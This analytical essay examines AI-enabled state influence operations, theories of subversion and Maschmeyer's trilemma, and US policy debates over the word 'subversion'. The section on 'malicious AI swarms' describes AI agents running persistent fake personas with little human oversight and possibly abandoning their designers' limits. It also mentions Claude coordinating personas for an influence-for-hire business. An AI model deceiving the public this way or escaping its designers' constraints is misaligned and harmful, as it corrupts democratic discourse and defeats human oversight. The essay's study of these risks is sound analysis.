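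*Russian meddling in U.S. elections* used an experiment with 916 American social media users to test how knowing about such meddling might affect trust. News reports about the Internet Research Agency may lead readers to think it changed other people's votes, which may make them doubt the result. The paper's subtitle states that news of disinformation's impact "can affect trust in electoral outcomes and satisfaction with democracy". This can happen even if the posts persuade no one. If Eady and colleagues are right that Russia's Twitter posts changed few minds, headlines that credited Russia with swinging the election could have hurt confidence more than the posts did.

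The reaction also depends on which party seems to benefit. *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* reports experiments in which Americans were more likely to lose faith in democracy when a foreign power sided with the opposing party than when it helped their own. Even modest intervention divided people along party lines. A Democrat and a Republican in Texas could therefore read the same report about the Talarico video and end up with different levels of confidence in the election.

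If a foreign state had altered the vote count, people ought to trust the result less. Distrust does damage when it goes beyond what the facts justify, for example when people assume a video decided a race though there is no evidence that it did.

The way officials present the facts seems to matter. Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* describes tests of *prebunking*, which means giving people accurate information before they encounter a false claim. Americans who received such information after the 2022 midterms had more confidence in elections and believed less in fraud, but only when it came without a warning that they might encounter false information. The warning may have offset the reassuring effect of the facts by reminding readers that there was something to worry about.

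Investigators should still disclose the operations they find. Voters can't take a foreign sponsor's interests into account if nobody tells them about the sponsor, and if an operation leaked after the election, the earlier silence would look like a cover-up. Investigators should also publish the operation's reach, as OpenAI did in its June report on data centres. If a report describes only the number of fake accounts and the sponsor's ambitions, readers have to guess at the effect, and many will overestimate it.

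### Slow effects on institutions

People who warn about the erosion of institutions usually expect it to happen over years, not through one video or one election. Repetition could plausibly contribute, because people tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before (the *illusory truth effect*). *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* notes that propagandists already exploit this by posting the same text from many accounts, and examines whether using AI to reword the text each time could make the tactic more effective.

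The few results on repetition are inconclusive. In the deepfake experiment, watching the fake video twice damaged Pelosi's reputation among Americans more than watching it once, but it didn't make the claims more believable. Velez and colleagues surveyed participants weekly for eight weeks and found no clear build-up. However, most participants heard the argument, which was about basic income, only a few times or not at all. That is very different from being told every day for five years that your elections are rigged.

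Researchers could not ethically run that test as an experiment, and an observational study would have trouble finding a comparison group because nearly everyone hears about foreign meddling in the news. Researchers would also have to separate the effects of foreign operations from those of domestic causes. Politicians who allege fraud without evidence can lower confidence in elections too, so a fall in trust after a Russian campaign might have little to do with Russia.

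The claim that these operations erode trust is therefore unproven, but the evidence against it is weaker than the small effects on opinion might suggest. Velez and colleagues asked about a policy, and Eady and colleagues asked about attitudes and votes, so neither study could have detected a gradual loss of faith in elections. Most experiments that did measure trust lasted a single session.

Researchers could learn more from sudden differences in exposure that they didn't create. For example, when a platform removes a large network of accounts, they could compare trust among people who had followed those accounts with trust among similar people who had not. They could also study Latvia, where AI assistants cite sources linked to hostile states far more often in Russian than in Latvian. Russian speakers differ from other Latvians in many ways, so a single survey would prove little, but repeated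 surveys of the same people could show whether trust falls faster among those who rely on the Russian-language answers.

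## Does the theory of subversion explain how states use AI?

Most AI-enabled operations reach few people and persuade even fewer, yet states keep running them. Kastner and Wohlforth argue that states lose so little when subversion fails that they can keep trying it. Their theory also predicts when states will hold back, so it can be tested against the recent evidence on AI.

### When a state chooses subversion

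In the theory, leaders turn to subversion when diplomacy with a rival isn't working. Kastner argues that they choose it because it is easier, cheaper and more flexible than military force. She told Massari that a sponsor can reduce its activity if tensions rise. The target's leaders gain flexibility too, because they have time to choose a response if the public hasn't heard about the attack.

A sponsor has to weigh these advantages against the risks of retaliation, escalation and a damaged reputation. A democratic government may also face a backlash when its own voters find out. Some harms appear decades later. The 1953 coup in Iran gave the United States a friendly government for 25 years, followed by a revolution and more than 45 years of hostility.

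A simple inequality captures the calculation. A state subverts a rival when

*pG* > *C* + *qR*

Here *p* is the chance that the campaign works, *G* is what the sponsor would gain, and *C* is the cost of running it. *q* is the chance that the target identifies the sponsor, and *R* is the damage the sponsor then suffers, including lost trust.

Differences in *R* explain most of the pattern in *Realism and great power subversion*. Great powers at peace can hurt each other badly, so they mostly limit themselves to propaganda and disinformation. A weak state can do little to a strong one, so strong states show less restraint against weak ones ("the gloves come off", as Kastner put it). Countries at war have less to fear from retaliation because the enemy is already attacking them. Divisions within the target affect *p* by giving the sponsor more factions to support.

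Wohlforth allows that leaders can miscalculate. He told Massari that they sometimes overdo subversion because they believe it will bring easy strategic gains. This is realistic, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a failed campaign could have been either a reasonable risk or a miscalculation.

### Why new technology may not help attackers for long

Kastner thinks that a new technology can give attackers only a temporary advantage, because defenders can use the same tools. Radio fits her argument. Western stations could reach Soviet homes directly, and the Soviet authorities responded by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. Jamming never worked completely, but it made listening harder.

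Her own example is Russia's interference in the 2016 US election, which she calls a "perfect storm". Russia faced an implacable rival, saw the dispute over Ukraine as existential and had a promising new technology, while the United States was "asleep at the wheel" after 25 years without an equal. Exposure of the interference then led the United States to improve its cybersecurity, create new institutions and strengthen its security culture. From 2018, Congress also gave US states more than $1 billion to modernise their voting infrastructure, although better voting machines don't prevent the use of fake accounts.

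Kastner concludes that democracies are more robust than people think. She describes ordinary citizens as pawns and victims of subversion, but also as the key to resisting it.

Lawfare's review of Jon Lindsay's book *Age of Deception* quotes a similar argument, that AI is unlikely to change the patterns of deception because technology didn't create them. The reviewer found it hard to tell whether some of Lindsay's statements were assumptions or conclusions. Kastner's view has a related weakness. She doesn't say how long defenders need to adapt, so an attacker's success is never clear evidence against her view.

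### Four predictions about AI

AI mainly lowers *C*, and only for some methods. It makes comments, articles and translations cheaper to produce, but it doesn't make arming rebels much cheaper. Suppose a campaign has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a policy change worth $100 million to its sponsor. The expected gain is $100,000. The sponsor wouldn't spend $1 million on the campaign, but it would spend $10,000 unless the expected cost of retaliation were more than $90,000.

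The theory therefore predicts more attempts, mostly at the milder levels, and more states able to make them. Because AI does little to reduce *R*, the theory also predicts that states will still reserve the harshest methods for weak states and wartime enemies.

The evidence that states are attempting more operations is only suggestive. *Content Warfare* (Farooq, 2024) reports that OpenAI's first list of covert operations, in May 2024, had five, from China, Russia, Iran and Israel. OpenAI has published many cases since, but they are a selection, so counting them can't show whether operations have increased. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) found that networks linked to Russia and China had used AI since at least 2022 to boost their existing tactics. Operators are clearly producing more material, as DC Weekly did, and are probably running more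 operations.

The prediction about milder methods fits what American officials have described. In *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026), Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes spoke of Russian disinformation and more targeted Chinese influence efforts before the midterms. Anonymous sources familiar with US intelligence said in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) that Russia was the most aggressive and that China and Iran were also active. But AI companies and social networks can see posts and can't see bribes or explosives, so their reports would feature mild methods whatever states were doing. Kastner herself counts sabotage among the tactics now on the rise.

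AI should also lead more states to run influence campaigns, because it removes the need for staff who write the target's language well. *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (Digitalist Papers, 2026) makes this point about foreign intelligence services. However, the University at Buffalo describes many countries starting online influence campaigns in the years after 2016, and chatbots became widely available only in late 2022. Russia's example may have led more states to start campaigns than AI has. Some of the newest operators are firms and exile groups, which a theory about states doesn't cover.

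The best recent test of the prediction about weaker targets comes from Latin America. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian operation that the company named "Dark Clark". The operators ran a bogus Social Research Center, supposedly devoted to the Indian diaspora in the region. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), local employees did genuine research for the center, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians. The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, but some of their work seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

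OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Recruiting unwitting staff is more intrusive than posting comic strips about American electricity prices, but forged documents are no harsher than a false accusation of sexual assault in Texas. The African Sahel fits the theory better, since the University at Buffalo reports that Russian interference there helped start coups and legitimise Russian mercenaries. The greater harshness there has more to do with the mercenaries than with AI.

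War seems to increase AI-enabled interference, as the theory predicts. Iran's network of seven invented journalists published more after the US-Iran war began in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). PRISONBREAK, an AI-enabled operation in 2025, also took place during a war.

The theory doesn't fit well with how Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT, which was mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them using it to create campaign content. If officials judge a campaign by such reports, they may overestimate *p* and keep paying for work that achieves little. Kastner and Wohlforth could call this a miscalculation, but agencies and contractors have a standing incentive to cause it.

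### Have defences kept up?

American defences have weakened since 2025, which poses a difficulty for Kastner's account. The Brennan Center reports that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence cut more than 500 staff, about 30 percent of its workforce, between January and August 2025. Its director then announced further cuts and plans to scale back the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Sources in DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) said that federal cooperation with states and industry was also weakening before the midterms. However, Warner and Himes reported better access to intelligence under the new director, Jay Clayton.

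Private defenders have done better. Researchers tied the Talarico video to a Russian group within a day. AI companies can now read some operators' plans, which nobody outside Russia's Internet Research Agency could easily do in 2016. This is good evidence for Kastner's claim that technology helps both sides, but the companies can read these plans only while operators use hosted products such as ChatGPT rather than models on their own computers.

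The public may be adapting too. R Street Institute's *AI and Elections* argues that Americans proved resilient to deepfakes in 2024 because they stayed sceptical of what they saw online. This scepticism helps against fake videos, but it also adds to the liar's dividend, the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake.

Defenders can therefore adapt, but they may not keep doing so. In *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, O'Neill (2026) is unsure whether the American system can keep pace. According to Wohlforth's article, the conditions for highly consequential subversion between great powers are limited and reversible. A government that dismantles its own defences can bring some of those conditions back.

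### Maschmeyer's trilemma

States try subversion because it costs little, and Maschmeyer's *subversive trilemma* explains why it often disappoints them. Maschmeyer defines the three things a sponsor wants as follows:

- *Speed* is the time between starting an operation and producing an effect.
- *Intensity* combines how severely the operation affects each target with how many targets it affects.
- *Control* is the sponsor's command of the system it has infiltrated and of the effects it produces through that system.

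Improving one of these tends to make the others worse. A sponsor who hurries has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. Expanding an operation gives more people a chance to discover it. Careful preparation improves control, but it takes time and usually means choosing fewer or less sensitive targets. Maschmeyer argues that a sponsor can maximise at most two of the three.

His main evidence comes from five Russian cyber operations against Ukraine. In 2014, hackers spent three months preparing to sabotage the computers of Ukraine's election commission. They moved fast and chose an important target, but they missed a security measure, and the Ukrainians undid the damage within 20 hours. The Stuxnet virus, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, shows that being careful takes time. It took about five years to develop and still spread beyond its target, which led to its discovery.

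There are two useful objections. Jason Healey argued in Lawfare that the trilemma overlooks factors such as attacks that hit a vast number of targets at once. Maschmeyer replied that larger attacks are also harder to control and don't necessarily serve the sponsor's goals. The second objection, from War on the Rocks, attributes US Cyber Command's slowness to an organisation built for patient intelligence work, not to the technology. If so, better tools alone won't make a slow agency fast, but secrecy doesn't make the delay unavoidable either.

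*The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer, 2022) extends the theory to any activity that relies on secret manipulation. Maschmeyer thinks AI may change how much a sponsor must give up, but is unlikely to remove the trade-offs.

### Does AI relax the trilemma for fake personas?

A network of fake personas posts publicly, but it still relies on secret manipulation because readers mustn't know that the accounts are fake. AI helps with speed, since one operator can write for hundreds of accounts in minutes, but it can't give a new account a long history. PRISONBREAK's operators created their accounts in 2023 and barely used them until 2025. AI would let an operator keep such accounts active in the meantime with almost no effort, but the operator would still have to wait for them to build up a history.

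For intensity, a lot depends on whether investigators can trace one account to the others. Suppose each account has a 1 percent chance of being exposed each month, and any exposed account leads investigators to the whole network. A network of ten accounts then has about a 10 percent chance of discovery in a month, compared with 63 percent for 100 accounts and 95 percent for 300. If nothing links the accounts, the operator of 300 loses about three a month and can easily replace them.

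AI can remove some links between accounts by giving each account its own style, vocabulary and posting hours, but it can't easily remove the rest. Accounts may share internet connections or payment details, and they have to promote the same claims for the network to have any purpose. Linvill tied the accounts behind the Talarico video to Storm-1516 because they had shared the group's earlier material, not because they wrote alike.

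Control remains the weakest point. CopyCop's operators accidentally published their instructions to the AI, and an operator with 300 automated accounts has far more output to check. Operators also can't control how an audience reacts. The Talarico operation was quick and reached a large audience, but the real former pupil denied the story within a day.

However, discovery does less harm to a persona network than to a hacking operation. A hack stops working once the victim repairs the software, but copies of the Talarico video were still circulating a week after X suspended the original account. The trilemma therefore constrains persuasion less than it constrains hacking, with or without AI.

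### The argument that AI swarms are different

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, argues that AI will do more than make old methods cheaper. It defines a *malicious AI swarm* as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

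On this view, human labour limited Russia's 2016 campaign. An AI swarm could map a social network, find the communities most open to a message and send each one its own version. It could run millions of small experiments and copy whatever worked. One person might direct thousands of personas that stay active for years.

The main danger Schroeder and colleagues describe is false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and several independent voices are more convincing than one voice repeated. An AI swarm could supply hundreds of apparently independent neighbours who all doubt the election commission. Most persuasion experiments pair one chatbot with one person, so their results don't rule out this effect.

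Some sponsors might not mind exposure, because news of a swarm would also make people doubt genuine users. The trilemma would hardly apply to these sponsors, since discovery would serve their purpose.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and no publicly described operation clearly meets their full definition. The "influence as a service" business came fairly close, because Claude coordinated its personas. In Anthropic's April 2026 tests, even the best models needed substantial human direction to run a campaign. Newer models are more capable, so that finding may already be outdated.

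The paper also gives Maschmeyer some support. It warns that groups of agents may develop their own norms and abandon the limits their designers set. A sponsor would then lose control because of autonomy and scale, much as the trilemma predicts.

Kastner and Wohlforth's theory suggests another limit. A campaign that swings a great power's election gives that power's government a strong reason to retaliate, while one that goes unnoticed does not. Success would therefore raise *R*, unless the sponsor was confident it would never be identified. Swarms would change relations between great powers more by preventing attribution than by writing more persuasively.

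### Evidence that would decide between the views

Maschmeyer says that operations that score high on speed, intensity and control, or that improve on all three at once, would count against his theory. To test this on persona networks, investigators would need to know when an operation began, how many accounts it had, how long it lasted and whether it affected the people its sponsor was targeting. The trilemma fails for these networks if large AI-run ones survive as long as small ones and follow their instructions, but it holds if they are discovered sooner or drift from those instructions.

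Known cases are a biased sample because they exclude any swarm that remains undiscovered. Leaked files, defectors and court records can reveal networks that nobody detected, as the GoLaxy documents partly did. Schroeder and colleagues suggest releasing AI agents into simulated social networks to test detection tools. These simulations could show which swarms escape detection, but not whether real people would believe them.

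If great powers at peace used AI to do each other serious political damage and suffered no retaliation, that would be strong evidence against Kastner and Wohlforth's theory. A few more elections like those in 2026, with many Russian attempts and modest effects, would fit the theory but wouldn't refute the warning about swarms, because that warning is about systems that may not have been used yet.

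### Is there a rival theory of when states act?

Research on influence operations has made good predictions about the cost of propaganda. In 2023 Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to make propaganda cheaper, bring in new actors and increase the role of firms for hire, and much of that has happened. But this research covers governments, parties and companies, so it has no general explanation for why a state that could attack holds back. The theory of subversion offers one because it concerns rivals who can retaliate.

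Some research explains the behavior of particular countries better than the theory of subversion does. Hanhijärvi attributes China's information campaigns to the Communist Party's wish to keep its regime stable and promote China's reputation, and Russia's campaigns partly to a wish to restore a Soviet-era sphere of influence. Ohlberg examines the Chinese bureaucracy in more detail, explaining why local officials hire contractors.

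Ohlberg's explanation and the cost-benefit theory predict that Chinese fake accounts will be active at different times. If the accounts become active mainly after local scandals, officials are probably protecting their careers. Rivalry between states is the better explanation if activity instead follows disputes with the United States or Japan, as it did when accounts attacked Takaichi over Taiwan.

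## What would calling these operations subversion change in practice?

Calling AI-enabled operations "subversion" would matter in practice if it changed which agency investigates them, what evidence investigators collect or how the government responds to the sponsor. Supporters of the term hope for all three changes. Critics fear that officials would use it against their own citizens, as governments have often done.

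### The argument for the word

Emzari Gelashvili, a former Georgian security official, makes the supporters' case in a Washington Examiner opinion essay, *The Soviet Union spent billions infiltrating the West* (2026). He sees today's Russian operations as an automated version of the KGB's covert political work. In 1983 the KGB planted an anonymous letter in an Indian newspaper claiming that the Pentagon had created AIDS. The KGB and its East German counterpart then brought in a scientist to make the claim sound academic, and it reached American television by the late 1980s. Gelashvili thinks a state can do the same sort of work in a morning with AI. He argues that Western governments respond badly because they treat "foreign subversion" as a question of which posts to remove.

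The essay's best evidence is Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that copied the websites of The Washington Post, Der Spiegel and other outlets. The US Justice Department seized dozens of the campaign's sites in September 2024, and replacements were online within 24 hours.

The cost-benefit calculation in Kastner and Wohlforth's theory helps explain why removal achieves so little. In the earlier example, a campaign cost $10,000 to run and had an expected gain of $100,000. If removals double the running cost, the sponsor still expects a net gain of $80,000, so long as nobody retaliates. If the target has a 10 percent chance of identifying the sponsor, it would need to threaten a penalty of more than $900,000 to deter the campaign at its original cost. If better counter-intelligence raised that chance to 50 percent, just over $180,000 would be enough. Sanctions and counter-intelligence therefore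 work best together, and most of both can come only from governments.

The word "subversion" also connects activities that different teams usually handle. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Russia funnelled payments to prominent right-leaning American influencers in 2024. US prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with secretly sending nearly $10 million to the American company that published the influencers' videos. The influencers were real people using their own names, so a platform searching for fake accounts would have found nothing wrong with theirs. Several said they hadn't known where the money came from. An investigator looking for subversion would have had a reason to ask who was paying, and whether the same sponsor was also behind a hack or a network of bots.

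Gelashvili's proposal makes little use of this advantage. The Washington Examiner essay calls for a government body whose only task would be to identify foreign, AI-generated networks of fake accounts, with no authority over Americans' political speech. Platforms would have to disclose the scale and origin of AI-generated campaigns, much as banks report suspicious transactions. The essay also calls for public funding for the investigators at OpenAI and Meta, but not for sanctions. A body with this mandate would have had no reason to examine the RT payments, and Congress could create it just as easily under the name "influence operations".

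The essay also uses the word "subversion" too broadly. Gelashvili writes that the West's "engagement economy performs the subversion automatically", meaning that algorithms spread divisive posts because those posts hold people's attention. That may be harmful, but it has no state sponsor, so it isn't subversion in Kastner and Wohlforth's sense. If a specialist in Russian intelligence departs from the narrow meaning within one essay, busy officials probably will too.

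Governments can impose sanctions without calling an operation subversion. A 2018 American executive order let the Treasury freeze the assets of foreigners involved in election "interference", which it defined to include covert and deceptive attempts to influence a vote. The stronger argument for using the term "subversion" is that it would remind officials to look for a sponsor and a purpose, when they might otherwise stop after finding the fake accounts.

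### How governments have used the word

In 1940 the US Congress passed the Smith Act, which made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government or to knowingly join a group that did. In 1949 a jury convicted eleven leaders of the American Communist Party under the Act for conspiring to teach and advocate such an overthrow. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 1951, but in 1957 it narrowed the law by distinguishing urging people to act from teaching an abstract doctrine. The offence is still in the federal criminal code, in a chapter called "Treason, Sedition, and Subversive Activities".

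The Internal Security Act of 1950 suggests that including a foreign sponsor in the definition of subversion may not protect domestic critics. The Act created a Subversive Activities Control Board, which could order a "communist-action" organisation to register with the government. To do so, the Board had to find that the organisation was controlled by the foreign power directing world communism, which in practice meant the Soviet Union. But Congress told the Board to consider how closely the organisation's views matched Moscow's, so agreeing with the Soviet government could count as evidence of being controlled by it.

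Britain has no crime of subversion, but it has had an official definition. In 1975 Lord Harris, a Home Office minister, defined subversive activities in Parliament as those that threatened the state's safety or well-being and were intended to undermine or overthrow parliamentary democracy "by political, industrial or violent means". Political and industrial means include lawful campaigns and strikes, so officials applying the definition had to judge what campaigners and strikers ultimately wanted. The domestic security service, MI5, kept files on Patricia Hewitt and Harriet Harman, who worked for a civil liberties organisation and later became cabinet ministers. MI5 says it no longer investigates subversion.

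China's criminal law punishes people who organise, plot or carry out the subversion of state power, and those who incite it by spreading rumours or slander. The offence doesn't require foreign involvement. Beijing imposed a similar law on Hong Kong on 30 June 2020, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Less than two weeks later, the city's opposition held an unofficial primary to choose candidates for the legislature. The organisers hoped to win a majority and force the city's leader to resign by voting down the budget. Hong Kong's constitution allows legislators to vote down the budget. Prosecutors charged 47 people with conspiracy to commit subversion. In November 2024, a court sentenced 45 of them to between four and ten years in prison.

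The Hong Kong case has none of the elements of Kastner and Wohlforth's concept except, perhaps, an aim that the authorities considered hostile. But both use the word "subversion", which could cause trouble for a company that operates worldwide. If OpenAI banned "subversion" in its usage rules, Chinese officials could ask why it let exiles use ChatGPT to write about the 47. A ban on deception gives them weaker grounds for that complaint, because most dissidents who publish an essay aren't pretending to be someone else.

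Wohlforth told Massari that a democracy that exaggerates the threat of subversion will "end up subverting" itself by repressing suspected foreign agents needlessly and undermining free speech and the rule of law. His warning fits the Sedition Act of 1798, which federal prosecutors used against newspaper editors who supported Thomas Jefferson. But Wohlforth also warns that a democracy that underestimates subversion will lose ground to autocratic rivals. He wants governments to judge the threat accurately and sees no need to abandon the concept.

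### The residents and the data centre

American politicians recently had to decide how to describe a foreign operation that repeats a sincere local complaint. On 4 June 2026, House Republicans claimed "strong evidence" that influence campaigns linked to China were at least partly causing the growing local opposition to data centres (Portuondo, 2026, *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*). Six days later, OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts behind "Data Center Bandwagon", whose operators posed as Americans angry about electricity bills.

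OpenAI's findings gave the Republicans' claim little support, since the comments had hardly spread. In The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition to US data centres* (2026), independent researchers also called the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference thin. Brumfiel's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) found that technology millionaires who blamed China for local opposition offered little direct evidence. The fake accounts existed, but nobody had shown that they created the opposition.

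Some politicians then sought penalties for Americans. Jason Smith, who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, said that China was funding many non-profit groups to turn the public against data centres, and asked the Treasury to end their tax-exempt status (interview in NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*). Brett Guthrie, who chairs the committee behind the 4 June letter, told The Washington Times (2026) that Americans should know who was "bankrolling the disinformation campaign".

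These politicians used the usual terms, "influence" and "disinformation", and residents still came under suspicion. Calling the operations "subversion" could make the suspicion worse, as a simplified example shows.

Suppose a county is about to vote on a data centre. Four hundred residents sign a petition against it because they expect higher electricity bills. A contractor working for a Chinese government agency runs 40 accounts that pose as locals and share the petition. One of the petition's organisers has secretly taken money from the contractor and knows where it came from.

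A platform that applies a rule against deception removes the 40 accounts and leaves the petition alone. This treats the residents fairly but misses the organiser, who is a real person using a real name. Under Yadav and colleagues' broad definition, the petition is itself an influence operation. Their further criteria would probably clear the honest signatories, but an official who knew only the definition might put the residents and the fake accounts in the same report.

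Calling the case subversion gives officials a reason to follow the contractor's money, which could lead them to the organiser. But to find one paid person, agents might look through the contacts and bank records of 400 people, 399 of whom have only agreed with a Chinese contractor about electricity prices. The 1950 law treated that sort of agreement as evidence.

The obvious remedy is to reserve the word "subversion" for the sponsor's hidden conduct and for people who knowingly help with it. The table compares this narrow use with a loose one and with a rule against deception. It also includes the case of a local group that openly takes money from a foreign donor.

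| Who | Rule against deception | "Subversion", limited to hidden conduct | "Subversion", used loosely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor's 40 accounts | The platform removes them | Part of the subversion | Part of the subversion |
| The organiser who knowingly takes secret money | The platform probably misses this | Part of the subversion | Part of the subversion |
| A group that openly names its foreign donor | No action | No subversion by the group | Officials may suspect the group |
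| A resident who unknowingly shares a fake local's post | No action | A target of the operation | Officials may suspect the resident |
| The other signatories | No action | No involvement | Officials may suspect them all |

Some members of Congress already draw this sort of line. John Moolenaar, a Republican critic of Beijing, said there were "legitimate questions about data centres" and accused the Chinese Communist Party of exploiting them, according to The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America's tech debates*. He also distinguished articles that Chinese state media had published openly from what he called more disguised methods. Representative Gooden's office (2026) published a July letter asking the Justice Department whether groups involved in AI advocacy were properly disclosing money from adversarial governments. A group can answer that question with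 its financial records, regardless of its views on data centres.

Limiting the word settles what to call the residents, but it doesn't fully settle whom to investigate. Investigators are looking for something hidden, so a suspicious official may think that a group with no visible Chinese money is hiding it well. Officials would also need a rule about when an inquiry can begin. They could require evidence of a link to the sponsor, such as a payment, an instruction or a shared account, and not count a political opinion as a link. In the example, the FBI could investigate the organiser once it had traced a payment from the contractor, but it would have no grounds to investigate the other signatories.

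Even that rule wouldn't stop politicians from using the accusation to win an argument. Sakwa's *Greater Russia*, a paper sceptical of the claim that Moscow is out to subvert the West, points out that covert operations can discredit policy differences that may be legitimate, because people accuse their opponents of colluding with the enemy. The residents could lose their credibility even if nobody investigated them. If the county ignored 400 voters because of 40 fake accounts, the operation would have distorted a democratic decision, but in favour of the data centre it attacked.

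### Who can judge what

AI companies and platforms can judge whether an operation is deceptive because they hold the prompts, login records and posts. Governments can better judge who sponsors it because they can intercept communications, recruit informants and compel banks to hand over records. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) says the federal government has a "distinct advantage" in detecting foreign operations. It recommends that officials alert platforms to what they find, and that companies watch for suspicious use of the interfaces through which bots generate text in bulk. It also recommends that companies publish regular reports on the scale of these campaigns.

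Companies have good reason to keep a term that describes behaviour, while a government that wants to punish a sponsor needs one that describes a state's responsibility. A platform that had to prove an account's sponsor and aim before removing it could leave an account like the one behind the Talarico video online for weeks. A government that punished deception as such would have to police false names on the internet, including those of people hiding their identity from an employer or an abusive former partner.

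Relying on companies alone has a drawback when they have an interest in the subject. A town that opposes a data centre has reason to want an independent check on OpenAI's account of who is behind the opposition. A government with its own evidence could provide that check if it wasn't also promoting data centres.

American politicians nevertheless put pressure on the companies before the 2026 midterms. On 20 October, the day the Talarico video appeared, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* that senior lawmakers wanted social media companies and AI developers to strengthen their safeguards against foreign campaigns and deceptive AI content. By then the federal government had given up much of its own capacity to counter them.

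### The American government steps back

The cuts began in February 2025 and affected most of the federal bodies that worked on foreign influence.

- *FBI.* On 5 February 2025, her first day in office, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force, as CBS News reported. Her memorandum gave two reasons, to free resources and to end the risk of "further weaponization" of prosecutors' powers.
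- *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.* The agency put more than a dozen staff who had worked on elections on leave. In March 2025 the administration cut $10 million from two cybersecurity programmes, one of which helped state and local election officials, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections lead to midterm worries* (2025). The agency has since lost about a third of its workforce, by the Brennan Center's account.
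- *State Department.* The department closed its Global Engagement Center, which coordinated responses to Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda.
- *Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).* In August 2025 the director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that other offices would absorb the core work of the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

ODNI's *Fact Sheet* calls the centre redundant because other intelligence offices already monitored foreign efforts to influence Americans. Emerson Brooking, a disinformation researcher at the Atlantic Council, disputed this in Arab News' *Trump slashing intelligence office workforce and cutting budget by over $700 million*, and said that Gabbard was ending the centre "in all but name". The fact sheet puts the saving at $7 million a year or more, about 1 percent of the over $700 million for the whole reorganisation, so saving money is unlikely to have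 been the main reason for ending the centre.

ODNI's more serious charge is that the previous administration used the centre to justify censoring its political opponents. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* rejects this charge, saying that the centre never recommended censoring a particular source and that in 2024 it reported both Russian operations and Iran's efforts to damage Donald Trump's candidacy. The centre also publicised a fake Russian video of postal ballots being destroyed in Pennsylvania, according to the article, which helped officials from both parties debunk the video quickly.

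These cuts suggest that a name does little to protect an agency. The centre was cut even though its title already included "foreign" and "malign". The law that governs it also refers to hostile efforts by named foreign governments, which is close to describing subversion without using the word.

Gelashvili would reply that the agencies became vulnerable because they treated subversion as a speech problem. There is some support for this in ODNI's main example, which concerns contacts between the centre's predecessor and social media companies before Twitter blocked a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop in October 2020. A body that traced sponsors and never discussed Americans' posts with platforms would be less open to that charge. The Washington Examiner essay also relies on an appeals court's criticism of the cybersecurity agency for helping to pressure platforms. It doesn't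 mention that the Supreme Court reversed the ruling in June 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether officials had acted unlawfully.

However, the ODNI fact sheet also attacks the 2017 intelligence assessment that Vladimir Putin wanted to help Trump win, calling it "manufactured". A Republican-led Senate committee had endorsed that assessment in 2020. This dispute is about what a foreign sponsor wanted, not removing posts. An agency devoted to countering subversion would have to judge the sponsor's aims in every case, so it might face more political attacks than the centre did.

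The demand for investigations didn't depend on the terminology either. The House Republicans' letter about data centres asked the FBI's director for a briefing by 18 June 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*. That was sixteen months after Bondi disbanded the FBI task force that specialised in the subject. The problem was usually called "foreign influence" on both occasions, but the political side that the accusation would help had changed.

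The choice of term matters more when it affects which cases prosecutors may bring. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register. Bondi's memorandum, which FARA.us (2025) quotes, limited criminal charges under the Act to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". King & Spalding's *Trump's DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025) points out that a literal reading may exclude influence operations altogether, because they put information into a country, whereas spies take it out. A prosecutor bringing another case like the one over RT's payments would therefore have a better chance of fitting it within the memorandum by calling the payments subversion, a traditional task of intelligence services, than by calling them an influence operation.

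The same law can also apply to domestic groups. In September 2025 a presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism and political violence directed a task force to investigate non-governmental organisations and Americans with close foreign ties who break the registration law or launder money while supporting groups that encourage domestic terrorism. FARA.us found it unclear how the memorandum fitted with Bondi's limits on criminal charges.
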